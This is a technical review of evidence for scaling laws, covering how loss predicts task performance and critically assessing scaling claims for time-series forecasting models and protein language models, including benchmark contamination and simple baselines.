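The link from loss to performance is much more reliable when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that loss on a task follows a power law in loss on general text:

L_task = E_task + K·(L − E)^κ

Here E and E_task are the floors of the two losses, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model size, learning rate or even the network's design made little difference. In direct comparisons, replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, changed the average task loss by at most 0.18. Replacing the educational web pages with the broader collection raised that loss by 0.56 to 0.87.

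However, they measured the loss on each correct answer, not whether the model would choose it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, their law also fitted a Mamba model that never did better than chance. The later work on small models by Lourie and colleagues partly addresses this. They plotted accuracy against loss for two transformer designs trained on the same data, using tasks easy enough for small models. Both designs followed the same trend. A team with fixed data can therefore use loss to choose between designs, but it still does not know what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached. The link between loss and accuracy also needs checking in each domain, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical loss performed quite differently on tasks.

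*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* fitted S-shaped curves from loss to accuracy on 66 tasks. Even with the true future loss, the predictions missed by 3.56 percentage points on average, and errors were about four times larger for new model families than for new seeds of familiar models. A neural network that used the loss on individual tokens cut the average error to 1.99 points, but it also needed the accuracy from the first 20% of the run it was predicting, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to start that run.

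*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) leaves out loss and fits accuracy Q directly to training compute C with the formula −ln Q = A/C^α, after adjusting for guessing. The 20-step jobs in the table above follow the same kind of curve, because the negative logarithm of their success rate is 20 times the loss. On twelve benchmarks, the formula predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit, with an average error of 2.0 points. The error reached 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These forecasts are good, but they extend only a short way beyond the fitted runs. The fit included only runs that scored at least five points above chance, so the method cannot predict when a model will first begin to succeed.

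### From level 4 to level 5

Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) come close to making this step in a new domain, particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, they trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fitted a scaling law to small models and used it to predict the loss of five later models, the largest with 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. Every prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. This is a success at level 4, although the five losses differed by only 3.5% from highest to lowest, so the largest error was about a fifth of that range.

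Uslu and colleagues then trained the models further on two standard sorting tasks and found that models with lower initial loss were better at rejecting unwanted jets. This trend covers 141 models, including the five large ones. A stricter test would have used only the small models to predict the large models' rejection rates. They limit their claim to this family of models and these two tasks.

To reach level 5, the river-height team would have to choose its task metric before training the large model. It might use the share of floods the model warns of three days ahead and the number of false alarms, both measured on the kinds of rivers where people will rely on the model. The smaller models must beat a simple baseline on this metric, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. The team would then fit both relations, from scale to loss and from loss to flood warnings, and publish a forecast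 of the metric itself.

The margin of error on that forecast has to include the errors from both stages of the prediction. If the predicted loss per step is 0.10 and could be wrong by 10% either way, the forecast success rate for the 20-step job runs from 11% to 17%. For a 100-step job, the same 10% error changes the forecast by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. If the team tries several metrics, it should report all of them, because otherwise readers will see only the ones that happened to scale. If it later adds satellite data or moves to another continent, it should measure the relation between loss and flood warnings again before relying on the old forecast.

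## Judging the claims for time series

Forecasters traditionally fit a separate model to each dataset. A time series foundation model is trained once on a large collection of series, such as electricity use, road traffic and web visits, and then forecasts series that were not in its training data. Since 2024, researchers have reported power laws for these models, a "scaling paradox" in which larger models forecast no better than smaller ones, and a "scaling era" in which larger models reliably forecast better.

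Larger models seem to forecast slightly better on average when trained on enough data with suitable settings. By the most detailed estimate, increasing the number of parameters 625-fold cuts the error by about 9%. Poor tuning, a different metric or test data that also appeared in training can easily change a result by that much.

### Two power laws from 2024

Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, trained transformers with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters on 8 billion data points. The data included sea temperatures, simulated energy use in buildings, traffic, share prices and recorded speech. The models predicted the next value of a series from up to 256 earlier ones. The fitted exponents for model size were 0.042 for squared error, 0.036 for CRPS (the score for a whole forecast distribution) and 0.151 for the log-likelihood loss. A model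 ten times larger therefore has about 9% lower squared error and 8% lower CRPS.

The third exponent depends on an arbitrary constant. The log-likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the actual next value. A density can exceed one, so this loss can be negative, and negative values cannot be shown on a log-log plot. The researchers therefore added 2, the smallest whole number that made every loss positive, and noted that such a constant can change the slope.

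The constant added to the loss has a large effect on the exponent. With 2 added, the fitted law puts the shifted loss at about 1.59 for 1,000 parameters and 0.28 for 100 million, which implies an exponent of about 0.15. Adding 3 to the same losses would have given about 0.06. Adding 2 fixes the floor of the power law at −2, but nothing in the data suggests that this is the best possible loss.

For squared error and CRPS, the curve had a mild break, and Edwards and colleagues fitted only the models beyond it. They said so, but they chose the starting point after seeing the curve, and the fit covers less than the five orders of magnitude stated in their abstract.

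They tuned the learning rate carefully, setting it for each model size from a fitted trend. This was necessary because the best rate fell as models grew, as it does in language models, and a small model could beat a larger one trained at a poor rate. When they varied the amount of data, a clear trend appeared only when they kept the mix of sources constant.

The test data are less convincing. They are a random 5% of the series from the same sources as the training data, and hundreds of thousands of those series are temperatures at points on one ocean grid. Many test series therefore have close neighbours in the training data, which may favour larger models if they memorise more of it.

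The study supports a level 2 claim, that error falls smoothly with size over a wide range. Its level 3 claim is weaker, because the exponents have no error margins and the formula has no estimated floor for the error, even though real series contain noise that no model can predict. The study did not test the law on a larger held-out run. Apart from a few examples, it left forecasts beyond the next value to later work, so it provides little evidence about forecasting, for example, a river's height three days ahead.

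*Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covered the same range of sizes with about 17 billion points from 39 datasets. It measured error on held-out data from the training sources and on separate benchmark datasets. The benchmark test is closer to how people use these models. Measured by log-likelihood, the two trends had similar slopes, and the models did worse on the benchmarks by a roughly constant amount. Measured by percentage error, size helped more on the benchmarks than on the held-out data. However, the models needed about 3 million parameters to beat exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values more weight, on the benchmarks.

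They also retrained two published designs, Moirai and Chronos, on their own data. Their special features mainly improved accuracy on familiar data, and enlarging these models improved accuracy on unfamiliar data less than enlarging plain transformers did. An exponent measured for one design may therefore not apply to another, even with the same training data.

Three choices limit what the fitted exponents mean:

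- **Learning rate:** The only maximum rate the paper gives is 0.001. If every size used it, the results of Edwards and colleagues suggest that some sizes were at a disadvantage, which could bend the curve.
- **Noise:** The researchers kept only series whose signal was at least 100 times as strong as their noise. Such series have a low floor, so size may help less on ordinary data.
- **Parameter count:** They left out the input and output layers. In a one-layer model with 1,000 counted parameters, these layers hold about 5,000 more, so the true span is much narrower than the plotted one.

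Yao and colleagues therefore also have good level 2 evidence, and their tests on unfamiliar data make that evidence more useful. Their power laws, which have no floor, are a provisional level 3 claim.

### The scaling paradox

The preprint *The Few Govern the Many* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, November 2025) seemed to contradict both studies. It compared two kinds of model at four sizes each. One kind was trained from scratch, with 85 million to 1.73 billion parameters. The other was a language model, either GPT-2 or the newer Qwen-3, adapted by training only a small part of it. On most datasets the larger models did no better, and often did worse. The preprint's abstract says that larger models "do NOT achieve better performance". The ICML 2026 version, *Revealing Scaling Paradox in Large-scale Time Series Models*, says that they "do NOT always" do so, which fits the evidence better.

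Many of the runs used very little data. Each model trained on a single dataset of 60,000 to 15 million observations. Even the largest dataset gave the 1.73-billion-parameter model less than one observation per 100 parameters, whereas Edwards and colleagues had about 80 observations per parameter for their largest model. With so little data, extra parameters can easily fit noise.

Qiu and colleagues tested the data-shortage explanation by training on 20% to 100% of each dataset. Both small and large models improved with more data, but the gap between them did not consistently narrow. This is only weak evidence against a data shortage, because even the full datasets were tiny for models of this size.

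A better test combined 41 datasets with up to 6 billion observations. The table gives the mean squared error on datasets represented in the training data and on eight that were not.

| Size | Adapted language model, familiar | Adapted language model, unseen | From scratch, familiar | From scratch, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.237 | 0.746 | 0.226 | 0.777 |
| Base | 0.226 | 0.748 | 0.250 | 0.815 |
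| Large | 0.223 | 0.749 | 0.254 | 0.872 |

With more data, the largest model beat the smallest in only one of four comparisons. Among the adapted language models, the largest had an error 6% lower than the smallest on familiar data, but size made no difference on unseen data. Among the models trained from scratch, the largest did 13% worse than the smallest on familiar data and 12% worse on unseen data.

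A shortage of data therefore plausibly explains much of the null result on single datasets, but probably not all of the later one. The largest model still had only about 3.5 observations per parameter, so we would expect its advantage to be small, but its error was 13% higher, which suggests that something else went wrong in training. Every model used the same learning rate, 0.0001, without a warm-up, and the researchers trained each one once, for at most three passes over the combined data. Given what Edwards and colleagues found about learning rates, that rate may have been a poor one for the largest models.

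Another result in the paper also points to training. The researchers found that most layers of the large models changed their inputs very little, so they removed about three-quarters of the layers and trained the rest further. The error of the largest from-scratch model fell from 0.254 to 0.224, about the same as the small model's error. They conclude that the extra layers were redundant. But the pruned model also had more training than the original, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from removing layers.

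The model sizes in these studies barely overlap. Edwards, Yao and their colleagues stopped at about 100 million parameters, while the smallest from-scratch model in the paradox study had 85 million. Error could therefore fall steadily up to 100 million parameters and then stop falling under Qiu and colleagues' training recipe. Their results refute the level 1 claim that a larger forecasting model is always better, as do the published results they cite for Moirai, whose large version had a higher error than the small one on four of six datasets. But to show that size cannot help, they would have to tune each size separately and give the largest models far more data.

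### Toto 2.0 and the trouble with ranks

Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems, came much closer to those conditions. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes five forecasting models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The team tuned the settings on a model with 10 million parameters and transferred them to all five sizes. The largest model had about 2,000 training points per parameter, although more than half of the points were synthetic.

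The paper reports that each model size did better than the next smaller one on two benchmarks. BOOM, Datadog's own benchmark, covers measurements from computer systems, and GIFT-Eval covers fields such as energy, retail and weather. The main results are average ranks, where 1 would mean a model beat every rival on every dataset. The last column of the table is calculated from the BOOM ranks and the exact model sizes.

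| Parameters | Training points | BOOM rank (CRPS) | Places gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.40 trillion | 7.17 | |
| 22 million | 3.40 trillion | 5.53 | 2.3 |
| 313 million | 5.04 trillion | 4.26 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 5.04 trillion | 3.96 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 billion | 5.04 trillion | 3.88 | 0.2 |

If size made no difference, five models would have a 1 in 120 chance of coming out in exactly this order. That is good evidence for level 1, but a rank is a poor basis for a scaling law because it also depends on the other models in the comparison. Suppose a model has an error of 1.00 and three others have errors of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Cutting the first model's error by 4% moves it from fourth place to first. Cutting it by a further 20% leaves its rank the same, because it is already first. If someone then releases a better model, its rank gets worse even though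 its forecasts haven't changed.

The shrinking gains in the last column could therefore mean that size is helping less, or only that few models are left to overtake. The pattern does not hold on GIFT-Eval, where the three largest models had ranks of 21.4, 21.1 and 20.3, so the last increase in size brought the larger gain.

The average ranks of the two largest models, with 1 billion and 2.5 billion parameters, differ by 0.08 on BOOM. If both models were in the same ranking and the larger one had beaten the smaller on every dataset, their average ranks would differ by at least one place. The smaller model must therefore have won on some datasets, and probably on nearly half.

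The design also varies training time along with size. The two smallest models trained for 400,000 steps and the others for 600,500. Khwaja and colleagues say the small models had stopped improving at that point, while the large ones had not. If so, the comparison is fair for a user choosing between finished models. But the increase from 22 to 313 million parameters, which brought one of the largest gains, also came with 48% more data, so that gain can't be attributed to size alone.

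On a third benchmark, TIME, which uses new datasets unlikely to be in earlier models' training data, the ranking no longer followed model size exactly. The model with 313 million parameters ranked ahead of the one with a billion parameters and had the lowest average error of all five models by one measure. The largest model still led on the other measures.

The paper concludes that scaling these models "is no longer a research question but a tool". Its evidence supports level 1 well and level 2 tentatively. A planning tool would have to let readers calculate what a model with 25 billion parameters would gain, and they cannot do so because the main text contains no fitted law. Plotting the five models' raw errors against their size, with repeated runs to measure the noise, would be a good start.

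### A law for 21 released models

*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presented a scaling formula. Earlier work had already suggested that size was not the only factor. Dai and colleagues report that Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the amount of history worth giving a model depends on how much data it was trained on. Dai and colleagues tested 21 released models, including all five Toto sizes, on 23 forecasting tasks, and varied how much history each model received and how far ahead it had to forecast.

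They measured absolute error and divided it by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. A ratio R below 1 therefore beats the naive forecast. With rounded numbers, their law is

ln R = 0.966 + 0.043·ln H − 0.362·ln T − 0.00185·ln N·ln T + 0.0222·(ln T)²

H is the number of steps forecast, T is the number of past values the model receives, and N is the model's size in millions of parameters. Only one term contains N. For a fixed T, the law is a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.00185·ln T, so larger models gain more from long histories. At T = 4,096, the exponent is 0.015.

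This exponent is very small. Multiplying the parameters by 10 cuts the error by 3.5%, and multiplying them by 625, roughly the span of the Toto family, cuts it by 9%. Halving the error would take about 4 × 10^19 times as many parameters. The 95% interval for the coefficient, from 0.0009 to 0.0032, implies a gain of between 5% and 16% for the 625-fold increase. That interval comes from resampling the datasets but not the 21 models, so it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models.

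The estimate is not far from that of Edwards and colleagues, whose exponent of 0.042 for squared error corresponds to about 0.021 for error on the original scale. The two studies used different models, data and tasks, so their rough agreement is some evidence that size has a real but small benefit in forecasting.

To test the law, Dai and colleagues removed all five Toto models, refitted it to the other 16 models and predicted Toto's results. For each model size, they averaged the results over five forecast lengths. The predictions missed these averages by 1.09% with 2,048 past values as input and 1.50% with 4,096. Such small misses are weak evidence for the law because forecast error barely changes with model size, and even a flat line would come close. If Toto's errors follow the published law, a flat line at their average would miss by about 3%.

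| Results predicted | Error of the full law | Error when size has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toto averages, 2,048 past values | 1.09% | about 3% (calculated) |
| Toto averages, 4,096 past values | 1.50% | about 3% (calculated) |
| Toto, 150 separate results | 11.53% | 11.84% |
| All 21 models, 1,070 results | 10.13% | 9.96% |
| Public benchmark results | 12.82% | 13.01% |

The first two rows are a modest success for the law. The calculated flat line had an advantage because it already has the right height, while the law had to predict both the height and the slope of Toto's curve.

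In the other three rows, the alternative is the same law, which the researchers refitted without the size term. This version does almost as well on Toto and slightly better on the full set, and the intervals for the differences all include zero. On individual results, the law's errors are larger than the entire effect of size. They shrink in the averages because a prediction that is 10% too high for short forecasts and 10% too low for long ones comes out about right overall. A user who needs forecasts of only one length therefore cannot rely on the law to be accurate to within 1%.

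Without Toto, the estimated effect of size depends on only seven models from three families: three Moirai, two Chronos 2 and two Chronos-Bolt. The largest has 311 million parameters, and the Moirai family mixes two versions of the design. The successful prediction for Toto is more surprising because it was based on so little evidence, but it could also more easily be luck.

Dai and colleagues give a specific formula and partly succeed in predicting results for a model family left out of the fit, which puts their claim at level 3 with some evidence at level 4. The two largest Toto models are about two and five times the size of the next largest model in the study, so the test provides little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

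The same experiments show more efficient ways to reduce error than adding parameters. On tasks with enough history, increasing the input from 1,024 to 2,048 past values cut the error by 3.5%, about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. Doubling the input again cut the error by only 1.3%. When the researchers trained an existing model, TimesFM 2.5, further on each task and gave it 512 past values, its error fell by 6.7%. According to their scaling law, achieving the same reduction through size alone, with the same input length, would take roughly 400 times the parameters.

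### Test data in the training set

With gains this small, it matters whether test information leaked into a model's training data. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data includes the benchmark series itself, from indirect leakage, where it includes a closely related series, such as one from a second sensor that recorded the same weather on the same days. *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found both kinds in existing evaluations and warned that they can make models look better than they are.

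Nobody yet has a firm estimate of the size of this effect. The 2026 study cites an earlier experiment on indirect leakage, in which training a small transformer on related, overlapping series changed its error by about 12% on average. That experiment had no reported error margin and did not use a released foundation model. Still, 12% is more than the 9% that Dai's law gives for 625 times the parameters. The 2026 study instead plants copies of a series in the training data and counts how many are needed before the model forecasts that series noticeably better. It cautions against assuming that a small effect in forecasting would also be small in language models, where even one copy of a test set lowers the loss.

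Leakage makes the line on a log-log plot too steep if larger models memorize more of the leaked data. If it lowers every model's error by the same percentage, the line moves down but keeps its slope. The risk of distortion is greater on charts that mix different developers' models. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by estimating the effect of size within model families. However, their tasks include electricity, transformer and weather datasets, and according to Khwaja and colleagues, datasets of this kind have been in training collections for years.

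Toto is better protected than most models against having seen its test data, because its initial training used no public data. But the team chose its settings and training data mix by their scores on GIFT-Eval's validation set, so that benchmark was not entirely new to the project. BOOM tests the same kind of data that Toto was trained on. TIME is the cleanest of the three tests, and performance followed model size least consistently on it. A stronger test would use only measurements recorded after all the training data.

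### Simple baselines

A scaling law can be correct even if every model it describes forecasts worse than a much simpler method. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, found that simple linear models consistently beat many well-known foundation models at forecasting measurements from cloud computing. Some of the foundation models suddenly produced erratic forecasts. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* reports competitive results from compressing the data with a standard statistical method and then fitting a linear model to each dataset. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) notes similar results for simple autoregressive models, which forecast each value as a weighted sum of recent ones.

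Some of these comparisons are uneven, because a linear model fitted to the target series has an advantage over a foundation model that was not trained on them. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the foundation model TimesFM 2.5 still had the lower error. Using 512 past values, its error was 9% lower than a linear model's and 5% lower than a small transformer's, even though both were trained on up to 8,192 past values from each task. But the tasks came from public datasets, so leakage may account for part of the lead.

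The advantage also depends on how far ahead the model must forecast. Khwaja and colleagues acknowledge that even their largest model lost some of the pattern in an artificial repeating signal when forecasting 8,192 steps ahead, where a properly fitted seasonal model would continue the pattern cleanly. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026) calls these models "a real shift in how forecasts get produced", but he also recommends a paper by Christoph Bergmeir whose title describes them as "Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped".

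*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Tan Jerome and Simon, 2026) also raises the issue of cost: a foundation model needs specialised hardware and engineering work, with no guarantee that it will beat XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The team forecasting river heights should therefore fit a seasonal model and a linear model to its own rivers first, then compare both with a small foundation model on the same recent floods. If the small foundation model trails the linear one by 20%, Dai's law gives little reason to expect that a model 600 times larger would catch up.

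## Judging the claims for protein models

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict the amino acids in natural ones. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins fold, design new proteins and estimate which mutations are harmful. The benefit of size depends on the use. Larger models predict natural sequences better, roughly along a power law, and infer structure better too. But when models rank mutations without training on laboratory measurements, their accuracy levels off at around a billion parameters, and the largest models often do worse than medium-sized ones.

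### What the models learn and what ProteinGym measures

Most protein language models are either masked or causal. A masked model predicts hidden amino acids, usually 15% of the chain, from the rest. A causal model reads the chain in order and predicts the next amino acid. Both types use cross-entropy loss, as text models do, and guessing randomly among the 20 amino acids gives a loss of 3.00.

In this field, fitness means how well a protein works, for example how stable it is or how tightly it binds its target. The standard benchmark is ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments in which laboratories made many variants of a protein and measured each one. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes the usual test as zero-shot, meaning the model has seen none of the measurements.

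Suppose a model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 0.60 and a replacement 0.06. The mutation's score is ln(0.06/0.60), or −2.3. Another replacement with a probability of 0.30 scores −0.7, so the model ranks it as less harmful. The benchmark then compares the ranking by score with the ranking by measurement, using the Spearman correlation. This is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The main result is the average correlation over all the experiments.

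The method works because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so they are rare in natural sequences. *Protein Language Models* (2024) points out that scaling up therefore relies on the assumption that sequence databases represent fitness accurately. But a sequence can also be common in a database because biologists have studied its species more than others.

### How loss falls with size

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, trained more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. They began with UniRef50, a common database that keeps one protein from each group of similar ones. It contains about 15 billion amino acids, so training on 200 billion meant 13 passes over the same data. With this repetition, going from 150 million to 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns for causal models. The large masked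 model overfitted, improving on its training data while getting worse on new proteins.

Cheng and colleagues added proteins from metagenomics to get more data, bringing the total to 194 billion amino acids. Metagenomics is the sequencing of DNA taken directly from environments such as seawater. They set seven compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^21 operations, found the model size with the lowest loss at each, and fitted power laws. The fit used about 260 runs.

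| | Causal models | Masked models |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size grows as | C^0.578 | C^0.776 |
| Best amount of data grows as | C^0.422 | C^0.230 |
| Loss falls as | C^(−0.027) | C^(−0.034) |
| Cut in loss from ten times the compute | 6% | 7.5% |

The fitted laws for loss have no floor, even though no model can predict every amino acid with certainty, because many positions in a protein can hold several different ones. A hypothetical law with a floor of 1.5 stays within about 1.5% of the published law for masked models across all seven budgets, but at a thousand times the largest budget it predicts a loss of 1.71 rather than the published law's 1.55.

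To test their results, Cheng and colleagues trained a causal model with 7.2 billion parameters and a masked one with 10.7 billion, using 11 and 17 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. They mainly compared these models with earlier ones that had used similar compute, not with a forecast of the loss. The masked model beat the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM2, a widely used family, on seven of eight tasks, but the margins were small. In predicting how brightly a protein glows, the masked model scored 0.69 and ESM2 scored 0.65, while a model with 470 million parameters and less than a fiftieth of the compute scored 0.67.

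The advice to favour large models also depends on not repeating data. With the same compute, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained for about five passes over the larger dataset came within about 0.01 of the 10.7-billion-parameter model's loss on new proteins. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) also found diminishing returns to size and a plateau in training loss.

The company Profluent extended this kind of work to its ProGen3 family of causal models. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues (2025) fitted laws for dividing compute between model size and data, and used them to scale up to 46 billion parameters. They trained the largest model on 1.5 trillion amino acids from a collection of 3.4 billion proteins. ProGen3 models are sparse, meaning each amino acid passes through only part of the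 network, so their parameter counts can't be compared directly with those of ordinary models.

Both studies make level 3 claims about loss. Using a law to plan a larger model is not enough for level 4.

### Where fitness prediction stops improving

Pascal Notin, who led the work on ProteinGym, reviewed its results in the 2025 essay *Have We Hit the Scaling Wall for Protein Language Models?* In several model families, zero-shot fitness prediction levelled off after about 1 billion parameters and declined after about 5 billion. Simple methods that combined a protein's structure with the sequences of its relatives beat models with billions of parameters.

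Notin also found Evo and Evo 2 near the bottom of the ranking. These are large models trained on DNA, which includes the instructions for making proteins and much else. Their low rank shows that a large amount of genetic data is not enough to predict fitness well. It provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the Evo models also differ from protein models in their data and design. Measuring that effect would require comparing several sizes of the same DNA model.

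Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, list three families in which larger models did worse.

| Family | Better on ProteinGym | Worse on ProteinGym |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million | 3 billion, 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion, 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion, 3 billion | 10 billion, 46 billion |

These results refute the level 1 claim that a larger protein model is always better at this task. The evidence is stronger for a plateau than for a decline. If size made no difference in these ranges, all three orderings would occur together about once in 54 tries. But the three families are on the list because their largest models did worse, so this figure overstates the evidence for a decline.

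A model might still contain useful knowledge that zero-shot scoring misses. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, looked for it in 370 experiments. They fed proteins into trained models, took the internal numbers each model computed, and fitted a linear model to predict measured properties from them. They tested three sizes each of two model families, ESM and CARP, up to about 650 million parameters. Their controls were networks with random parameters and networks with shuffled trained parameters.

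The ten tasks fell into three groups:

- **Structure:** on three tests of predicting local structure, such as whether part of a chain forms a helix, results improved with size, with longer training and with the use of deeper layers.
- **Properties that benefited from training but did not keep scaling:** on five tasks, including heat stability and location in the cell, trained models beat the controls, but longer training and deeper layers brought no consistent gain.
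- **No benefit:** on two tasks that required predictions for proteins with more mutations than those in the fit, training did not help at all.

Scores on three of the five tasks in the middle group did improve with model size. But on two of those three, scores improved in similar proportion for networks with random parameters. A larger network gives the linear model more numbers to work with, which can raise the score even if the network has learned nothing about proteins. A team that compared only trained models would have attributed this gain to the larger models having learned more biology.

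The study tested only three model sizes, which can barely show a trend, and the largest is smaller than the size at which Notin saw the plateau begin. The researchers could not estimate the noise between training runs, and they chose their cut-offs for scaling somewhat arbitrarily. They also left the models' own parameters unchanged, although retraining the whole model often works better. Their results are good evidence that lower loss does not reliably improve predictions of function, but they do not show what happens at 10 billion parameters.

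### Why a better sequence model can rank mutations worse

Hou and colleagues offer an explanation for the decline based on the likelihood a model gives to the natural protein. They measure this likelihood as the average negative logarithm of the probability of each amino acid, which is the loss on that one protein. Training lowers this number, and it falls further in larger models, which means they give natural proteins a higher likelihood.

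Too much confidence makes the mutation scores less informative. Suppose a model gives every original amino acid a probability of 0.99. The other 19 share the remaining 0.01, so a replacement with an equal share scores −7.5 at every position. A model that gives all 20 amino acids the same probability scores every mutation zero. Neither model's scores distinguish a position where almost any change is harmful from one that tolerates most changes. Large negative scores do no harm by themselves, because the Spearman correlation uses only the ranking.

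PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer, is a clear example. In two laboratory experiments, about 20% of its mutations were harmful. The smallest ESM2 model, with 8 million parameters, gave most mutations scores near zero, while the largest, with 15 billion, gave most of them strongly negative scores. Both models' scores had correlations below 0.3 with the measurements. The model with 150 million parameters separated harmful mutations from harmless ones best, with correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability.

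Hou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 154 ProteinGym experiments, which covered almost 487,000 single mutations. The ESM2 models performed best when a protein's average negative log-likelihood was about 1.2, a typical probability of 0.30 per amino acid, and worse when the likelihood was much higher or lower. Other model families, including some that use structure as an input, showed the same bell-shaped curve, peaking at a similar level. Medium-sized models do best overall because they give the most proteins likelihoods near the peak.

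They also split the task into identifying the sensitive positions and ranking the 19 possible replacements at a single position. Performance peaked only on the first part. On the second, it kept rising with likelihood, although no model on ProteinGym averaged a correlation above 0.3 on that part.

Models fitted separately to each protein's relatives did not show the bell-shaped curve. The simplest, which counts how often each amino acid occurs at each position, reached an average correlation of 0.36. ESM models did best on proteins where their likelihoods matched these family patterns, and the match was closest at moderate likelihoods. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a large model's position-by-position likelihoods with those of a model fitted to the protein's relatives before using the large model on that protein. They suggest a minimum correlation of about 0.5.

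The theory also accounts for an apparent exception, the earlier finding that larger models do better on proteins from viruses. These proteins are scarce in training data, so even large models give them fairly low likelihoods and have not yet passed the peak.

Overconfidence may explain only part of why ProGen3's largest models did worse, because the bell shape was weaker for ProGen3 and another causal family, RITA. Hou and colleagues also worked mostly with published models, whose likelihoods they could observe but not set. A direct test would be to train several models of the same size to different levels of confidence and check whether their mutation rankings change as predicted.

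Even if the theory is right, correcting the overconfidence might only turn the decline into a plateau. Near the peak, ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well, so size seems to help mainly by raising poorly known proteins to a moderate likelihood.

### Fourteen years of sequence data

More data might help even if larger models do not. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested this in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* with 14 models of the same size from the AMPLIFY family, each trained on a different yearly version of the UniRef100 database from 2011 to 2024. They scored each model on 213 ProteinGym experiments.

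Later databases generally gave better results, but performance fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database grew by about a billion sequences. The best year's average correlation was 0.38, not far above the 0.36 that Hou and colleagues got from counting amino acids on a somewhat different set of experiments. These results support a level 1 claim about data but not a level 2 claim, because there is no smooth trend to extend.

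The fluctuations could have several causes. New sequences increasingly resembled old ones, so the amount of new information grew more slowly than the number of sequences. Each model was also trained with only one random seed. Hou and colleagues compared five copies of another protein model that differed only in their seeds, and for about 10% of proteins the average negative log-likelihood differed by more than 0.5. Averaging over 213 experiments removes some of this noise, but without repeating the training with other seeds, we cannot tell how much of the fall after 2018 was due to the data.

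Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not yet reached data saturation, the point where more data stops helping. An erratic curve is weak evidence for this conclusion, since noise would also make a levelled-off curve go up and down. The models were also small, with about 120 million parameters, and a larger one might have made better use of the later databases.

The result was clearer for beta-lactamase, a well-studied enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. The correlation rose from about 0.25 with the earliest databases to more than 0.6 with later ones. But a simple model fitted to one laboratory experiment on the enzyme reached about 0.6 on the other experiments, whichever year's AMPLIFY model supplied its inputs. One set of measurements therefore improved predictions about as much as a decade of new sequences did. Adding a second and third set improved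 them further.

### Whether the average hides progress

One objection to the plateau is that it appears in an average of very different tests. Carlin notes in *The problem with ProteinGym* that the benchmark combines measurements of binding, growth, stability and other properties, and sometimes doesn't give the model crucial information. For example, an experiment may measure how well an enzyme acts on a particular molecule, but a sequence model cannot take that molecule's identity as input. When Carlin plotted performance against model size for each experiment separately, performance improved with size in some experiments but not in others.

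The objection is fair, and the results for viral proteins support it. A laboratory that works on viruses may do better with a larger model even if average performance declines. Spinner and colleagues also found that results differed by type of experiment, with newer data improving them most steadily in tests of an organism's overall fitness.

But we should expect scores to rise with model size in some experiments by chance. RITA has four sizes, and if size made no difference, about nine of 217 experiments would still show an improvement at every step. Carlin suggests that a subset of experiments might be a better guide to model quality than the overall mean. If researchers choose that subset because its scores rise with size, they can't use it to show that size helps. They would have to choose it by a biological criterion, such as including only stability tests, and then check the trend in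 a new family of models.

### Structure still improves

The strongest case for scaling in proteins comes from structure prediction. ESM Cambrian (ESMC), a successor to ESM2, comes in three sizes, with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. Biohub's paper *ESM Cambrian*, revised in September 2026, reports how well the models identify contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein. The researchers fitted a trend to smaller runs, and it predicted the contact precision of the larger models.

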